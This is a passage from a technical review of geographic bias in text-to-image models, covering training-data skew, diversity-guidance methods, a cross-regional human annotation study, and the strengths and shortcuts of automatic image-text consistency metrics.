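The training data may be one cause. Hall and colleagues searched about 14.8 million image-caption pairs from LAION-2B-en, the English-language collection used to train the open LDMs, and found fewer than 50 with captions containing "car" or "bag" together with "Africa" or "Europe". The matching pictures tended to show colorful scenery, and those for Africa were less likely to show the car or bag mentioned in the caption. This fits the markedness explanation, but the matches are few and come from a search of less than 1 percent of the collection.

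Abhipsa Basu, who co-led the work on GeoDiv, also led a much larger caption study, *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took up to a million captions for each of 20 subjects from each of three large datasets, including a cleaned version of LAION's English collection. They used a language model and a database of place names to assign captions to countries, and a classifier to remove pictures that did not show the subject. The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0 percent of the images they could assign to a country, African countries for 3.8 percent and South American countries for 1.8 percent. A country's share of the images correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82).

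More than half of the captions named no place, including two-thirds of those for cars in the LAION collection. The study is therefore a better guide to what a model could learn from place names than to where the pictures came from. The former is arguably more useful for explaining region and country prompts.

Scarcity explains only part of the problem. In the LAION data, the number of images from a country correlated only moderately with how varied they were (0.54). Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, since many of Norway's showed mountains and bridges. Images in Stable Diffusion 1.3's training data were on average 2.7 times as diverse as the pictures it generated of the same subjects and countries. The generated pictures had moderate to high precision, but recall was close to zero. For example, the generated Indian cars looked old and battered, while cars in the real images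 varied widely.

So the model lost variety that was present in its data. Guidance is a likely contributor, because Astolfi and colleagues found that increasing it improves realism and consistency but reduces diversity. Guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt, so if captions about Africa feature more scenery than other captions, it would exaggerate the scenery too. No one has tested this explanation directly with region prompts, but one of the attempted remedies is relevant to it.

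### Attempts to reduce the gaps

In *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of steering an existing LDM without retraining the whole model. They scored each by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. On GeoDE, the unmodified model averaged 0.364, with 0.322 for Africa, its worst region. Steering the model away from the region word in its own prompt raised the average to 0.420 and the worst region's score to 0.401. This would be expected if the region word had too strong an effect on the model's images.

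Their own method did better, raising the average score to 0.455 and the worst region's score to 0.444. It pushed each new image to differ from those already generated and used two real photographs to keep the images from drifting too far. Without the photographs, the images became more varied, but precision fell from 0.413 to 0.349 and consistency also dropped.

Dall’Asen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Utility of Synthetic Images through Chamfer Guidance*, used real photographs more directly. While generating a batch of images, their method measures the average distance from each real example to the nearest generated image, and from each generated image to the nearest real example. It then adjusts the batch to reduce the first average, which encourages variety, and the second, which encourages realism. In tests of geographic diversity on GeoDE and Dollar Street, the method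 improved average F1 by 6.5 percent and worst-region F1 by 5.7 percent over earlier methods.

Both methods require suitable photographs of the object, which an ordinary user may not have. The results may also overstate how well the methods work. If the guiding photographs come from the same dataset as the photographs used for scoring, a model can score higher by imitating that dataset's framing and lighting as well as its stoves and cars. Guiding with GeoDE and scoring against Dollar Street, or the reverse, would show how much of the improvement is geographic.

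## How the measurements compare with people's judgments

All three indicators are computed automatically. People might judge the same images differently, and their judgments might depend on where they live. In *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) tested this with annotators in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia.

### The annotation study

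The study covered bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. The real photographs came from GeoDE. The generated images came from paid versions of DM w/ CLIP Latents and LDM 2.1, with prompts that named either the object alone or the object and a region.

The first task used 15,300 triplets, each with a reference image and two images to compare with it. If the reference was real, the other two were generated, and vice versa. Annotators marked which images showed the object, chose the image whose object looked more like the one in the reference, and said how confident they were. They also chose the more appealing of the two comparison images. The second task used 6,600 single images, of which 1,800 were real. Annotators said whether the object was present. If it was, they ticked every geographic region where they thought similar objects could be found, then did the same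 for the background.

One person in each of three regions judged each of the 21,900 items, for a total of 65,700 judgments, which fits the paper's figure of "over 65,000". That figure apparently includes annotations later removed by a quality filter, which required annotators to recognize the object in at least 90 percent of the real photographs. The filter removed about 13 percent of the annotations in the first task and 2 percent in the second, which would leave roughly 59,000. The annotations came from 20 people in Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia, all working in English.

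The filter catches careless work, but it also removes people who have a different idea of what a cooking pot is. So the study probably understates how much people disagree about objects.

Afterwards, annotators could answer a survey about how they made their decisions. The paper's abstract reports 20 responses, while its methods section reports 23 (5 from Africa, 8 from Europe and 10 from Southeast Asia).

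### What people accepted as representative

An in-region annotator lives in the region that an image comes from or was prompted to show. For real photographs, in-region annotators were more likely than others to say that the object and background looked like their region. For generated images, the results were mixed. When the two groups disagreed, in-region annotators more often accepted plain scenes, such as a bag with no distinctive pattern or a car on a nondescript street. Out-of-region annotators more often accepted stereotypes, including rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure for Africa and Southeast Asia, simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia, and saucy pasta for Europe.

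The survey answers are consistent with this. A respondent in Southeast Asia recognized European backgrounds by whether the "place is classy or elegant", and one in Europe recognized African ones because "houses were not developed". But respondents in all three regions relied on stereotypes, and some looked images up on Google, which could introduce any bias in the search results.

Part of the difference may come from what annotators know rather than from stereotyping. A plain bag could come from anywhere, so the correct answer is to tick every region, but someone who has never been to Africa has little evidence for ticking Africa. A habit of ticking one's own region could also explain the result for real photographs, but it doesn't explain why in-region annotators rejected stereotyped images that outsiders accepted.

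These results support using GeoDE as the reference for the Region Indicator and the Object-Region Indicator, because its photographs look more typical of a region to people who live there than to outsiders. They also support the interpretation in *DIG In* that low scores for Africa partly reflect stereotypes, since in-region and out-of-region annotators disagreed about the same kinds of scene.

### Appeal and the presence of the object

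Annotators in different regions agreed less about appeal than about similarity, and least about the appeal of images of Europe. They tended to prefer clean, new and colorful objects to rusty cars, dull pots and plain bags, but their other preferences conflicted. Some preferred a striking, stereotyped background even when the object was less prominent, while others chose a small, distant dog over a close-up with unrealistic colors. A model trained on such preferences could produce both newer-looking objects and more stereotyped settings.

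Some researchers use precision as a measure of appeal. To test this, Hall and colleagues took pairs of generated images in which only one was close enough to a GeoDE photograph to count toward precision. For most objects and regions, annotators picked that image as more appealing more than half the time, which is better than chance. Precision therefore tracks appeal to some extent, probably because GeoDE's rules call for clear pictures of large objects. *DIG In* used precision only for realism, so disagreements about appeal don't count against its indicators.

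Annotators in every region found that LDM 2.1 left out the named object most often, yet they rated its images the most geographically representative. This matches the earlier finding that the model often produced scenery instead of the object. Annotators also disagreed about what counts as the object. Those in Southeast Asia rejected some images generated for "storefront in Southeast Asia" that people elsewhere accepted, and the same happened with cooking pots in Africa. Annotators even rejected some real GeoDE photographs of cooking pots taken in their own region.

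### Testing the automatic scores against people

Hall and colleagues compared the Inception v3 feature extractor used in *DIG In* with CLIP and DINOv2 by checking how often annotators chose the image that each extractor placed closer to the reference. When the two images were about equally far from the reference, all three extractors did little better than chance. When the distances differed greatly, annotators almost always chose the closer image. When the difference was moderate, CLIP and DINOv2 matched people's choices significantly better than Inception v3 did.

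This weakens both indicators that use precision and coverage, because whether an image counts as realistic can depend on distances that people wouldn't recognize. But the ranking of extractors was the same for every region shown and every annotator location, so there is no sign that Inception v3 fails mainly on images of Africa. Sureddy and colleagues also found the lowest background coverage for Africa with a different kind of extractor. The exact scores in *DIG In* are therefore less trustworthy than its broad regional pattern. The test also doesn't perfectly match the indicators, since annotators compared objects while precision and coverage compare whole images.

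CLIPScore did badly when the text included a region's name. Generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which were often strongly stereotyped, scored 2 to 5 points higher than generated images of Europe or real photographs. At similar scores, in-region annotators were also more likely than others to find a real photograph representative. DM w/ CLIP Latents generates images from CLIP embeddings, which could raise its CLIPScores, but this wouldn't explain why its images of Europe scored lower. The result supports the decision in *DIG In* to leave the region out of the Object Consistency Indicator, and counts against scoring the full prompt, as *EvalGIM* later did.

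When CLIPScore was computed with only the object's name as the text, low scores were a useful sign that the object was missing. Above a threshold of about 0.21 for GeoDE and DM w/ CLIP Latents and 0.25 for LDM 2.1, the object was almost always present. The score was about equally informative for annotators in all three regions.

This partly supports the Object Consistency Indicator, which uses the 10th percentile and so focuses on low scores, where CLIPScore is most informative. But if that percentile is 0.27 for one region and 0.30 for another, both are above the threshold, and the gap probably doesn't mean that more objects are missing. Reporting the share of images below the threshold would be clearer. The threshold also varies by model, so comparing regions within one model is safer than comparing models.

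### What makes a good consistency metric

In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross and colleagues tested CLIPScore against three newer metrics that break a prompt into questions. For TIFA, a language model writes questions about the prompt, such as "is the dog purple?", and a second model answers them from the image. The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. DSG works similarly, but if the image has no dog, any answer about the dog's color counts as wrong. For VPEval, a language model writes a short program that calls several tools, including an object detector and a text reader.

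Ross and colleagues argue that a consistency metric must respond to both the text and the image, and must not reward known shortcuts. A new metric should also beat chance and existing metrics, and add information that existing metrics lack. It helps if a person can see how the score came about, which is possible with question-based metrics but not with CLIPScore.

The team first correlated the scores with properties of the prompts. On captions from COCO, longer prompts had lower scores on the three question-based metrics, with a correlation as strong as −0.94 for DSG. This could be a flaw in the metrics, or long prompts could simply be harder to draw. Correlations with "visual" properties were close to zero, which the team took as a sign that the metrics make too little use of the image. That inference is weak because none of these properties, such as how easily the prompt's words call up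 a mental picture, described the generated image.

Replacing each image with a random one is a better test. It made every metric's score fall sharply, so the metrics do use the image. But when a language model answered the questions without seeing any image, the scores were only slightly lower than the original ones.

This happens because the expected answers rarely vary. On COCO prompts, "yes" was the right answer to at least 99 percent of the yes-or-no questions, and the first option was right for about 94 percent of the multiple-choice questions. Models that answer questions about images are known to favor both answers. Ross and colleagues point out that a program of a few lines could give these answers without looking at the image. By their figures, it would score about 97 on TIFA, while real photographs scored 83.

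The bias means that a high score is weak evidence that an image matches its prompt. Comparisons between models still mean something, because the questions are the same for every model. GLIDE scored 65 on TIFA and DM w/ CLIP Latents scored 85, and neither the bias nor prompt length could produce that gap by itself.

No metric met all the criteria. The three question-based metrics correlated strongly with one another, so each added little to the others, and all three were vulnerable to the shortcuts. CLIPScore avoids the yes-bias because it asks no questions, but it can't be interpreted in the same way and largely ignores word order. Ignoring word order hardly matters for the Object Consistency Indicator, whose text is just "bag" or "car".

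*Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) tested whether metrics correctly ranked images by how far they departed from a prompt. TIFA, DSG and similar newer metrics did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on errors that image generators make naturally.

### Have newer metrics fixed these faults?

Newer metrics have fixed some of the problems with earlier ones. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" to a single question, whether the image shows the prompt. A model inclined to say "yes" gives every image a high probability, but better matches can still score higher. In *Multi-Modal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025) compared scores from several metrics with human ratings of images from older generators. The rank correlation was 0.29 for CLIPScore, 0.46 for TIFA, 0.57 for DSG and 0.68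 for VQAScore with the best of the models they tried. With two other models, VQAScore did worse than DSG, so the choice of model matters as much as the method.

*CROC* (Leiter, Asano and colleagues, 2025) addressed the shortcuts more directly. It paired prompts such as "a white sheep" and "a blue sheep" with matching images and checked whether each metric scored the correct match higher. When the prompt stays the same and only the image changes, a tendency to answer "yes" doesn't improve a metric's results. VQAScore did best in most settings, but many metrics failed on negation, and every open-source metric confused body parts in at least 24 percent of cases.

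Metrics also go out of date. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared people's judgments with scores from GenEval, a popular test that relies on an object detector and CLIP. The scores were within about 3 points of people's for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The detector was trained on COCO photographs and missed objects that newer models drew in unfamiliar ways. The CLIPScore threshold of 0.21 to 0.25 comes from two older generators, so it may also need rechecking.

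Their replacement, Soft-TIFA, scores an image by combining the probabilities of the correct answers to one question about each object, attribute and relation in the prompt. It ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for VQAScore and 91.6 percent for TIFA. The small gap suggests that much of the improvement since 2023 comes from better question-answering models.

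The automatic judge in *GenOlympiad* (2026) agreed with the majority of three people on 95.3 percent of questions. On 117 questions that required the judge to ground its answer in evidence, it agreed 91.5 percent of the time with that step and 68.4 percent without it. By October 2026, literal questions about an image were a much smaller problem than they had been for the metrics that Ross and colleagues tested.

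Questions about culture remain harder for automatic metrics. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10,000 ratings of generated scenes, such as greetings and religious ceremonies, from people in the ten countries shown. The best metric had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with people's ratings of how well an image matched its prompt, and CLIPScore did consistently poorly. But the correlation between one person's ratings and another's was only 0.38, so even a better judge model would have little room to improve on the best metric.

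### Whose judgment should count

The annotation study provides little evidence about disagreement within a region because only one person per region judged each item. A difference between Africa and Europe on a single image may therefore reflect only the views of two individuals. Averaging over thousands of images helps, but some annotators completed fewer than ten jobs and others hundreds, so a few people could shift a region's average. The annotators in Africa lived in Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, the countries that supply most of GeoDE's African photographs. People in Kenya or Senegal might find those photographs less familiar.

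People from the same country don't always agree either. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), two Nigerian men were fairly satisfied with a set of generated images that a Nigerian woman, the only one of the three still living in Nigeria, found demeaning. Three people are too few to show whether gender or residence explains the difference, but a study with a single in-region annotator would have missed the disagreement.

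Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, go further and argue that cultural representation has no single correct answer. They held workshops with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who judged images by their own experience and often worked out their views in discussion. Qadri and colleagues want communities to help decide what an evaluation measures, though they accept that simpler scores may suit depictions of the physical world. Such scores may therefore suit images of cars and stoves better than images of a "typical" African street.

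When residents and outsiders disagree, how much weight each group's answers deserve depends on the question. Residents can better judge whether a kind of pot is common where they live, though someone in Cape Town may know little about rural homes elsewhere in Africa. Outsiders' answers are poor evidence about the region but good evidence about which stereotypes an image would confirm for them. Averaging the two groups' answers together loses both kinds of information. A majority vote would be worse, because two of the three people who judged each image of Africa lived outside it.

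Hall and colleagues likewise recommend comparing judgments from people inside and outside a region, and avoiding majority votes that hide disagreement. They advise having several annotators per region judge whether an object is present, and telling them whether to follow a set definition or their own view and whether they may look things up. For automatic scores, they recommend newer feature extractors such as CLIP or DINOv2, a reference dataset that fits the purpose, and a threshold for CLIPScore when it compares an image with an object's name. They would avoid using CLIPScore with a region's name, or do so only with caution. They acknowledge that some researchers can't afford to collect several judgments per image.
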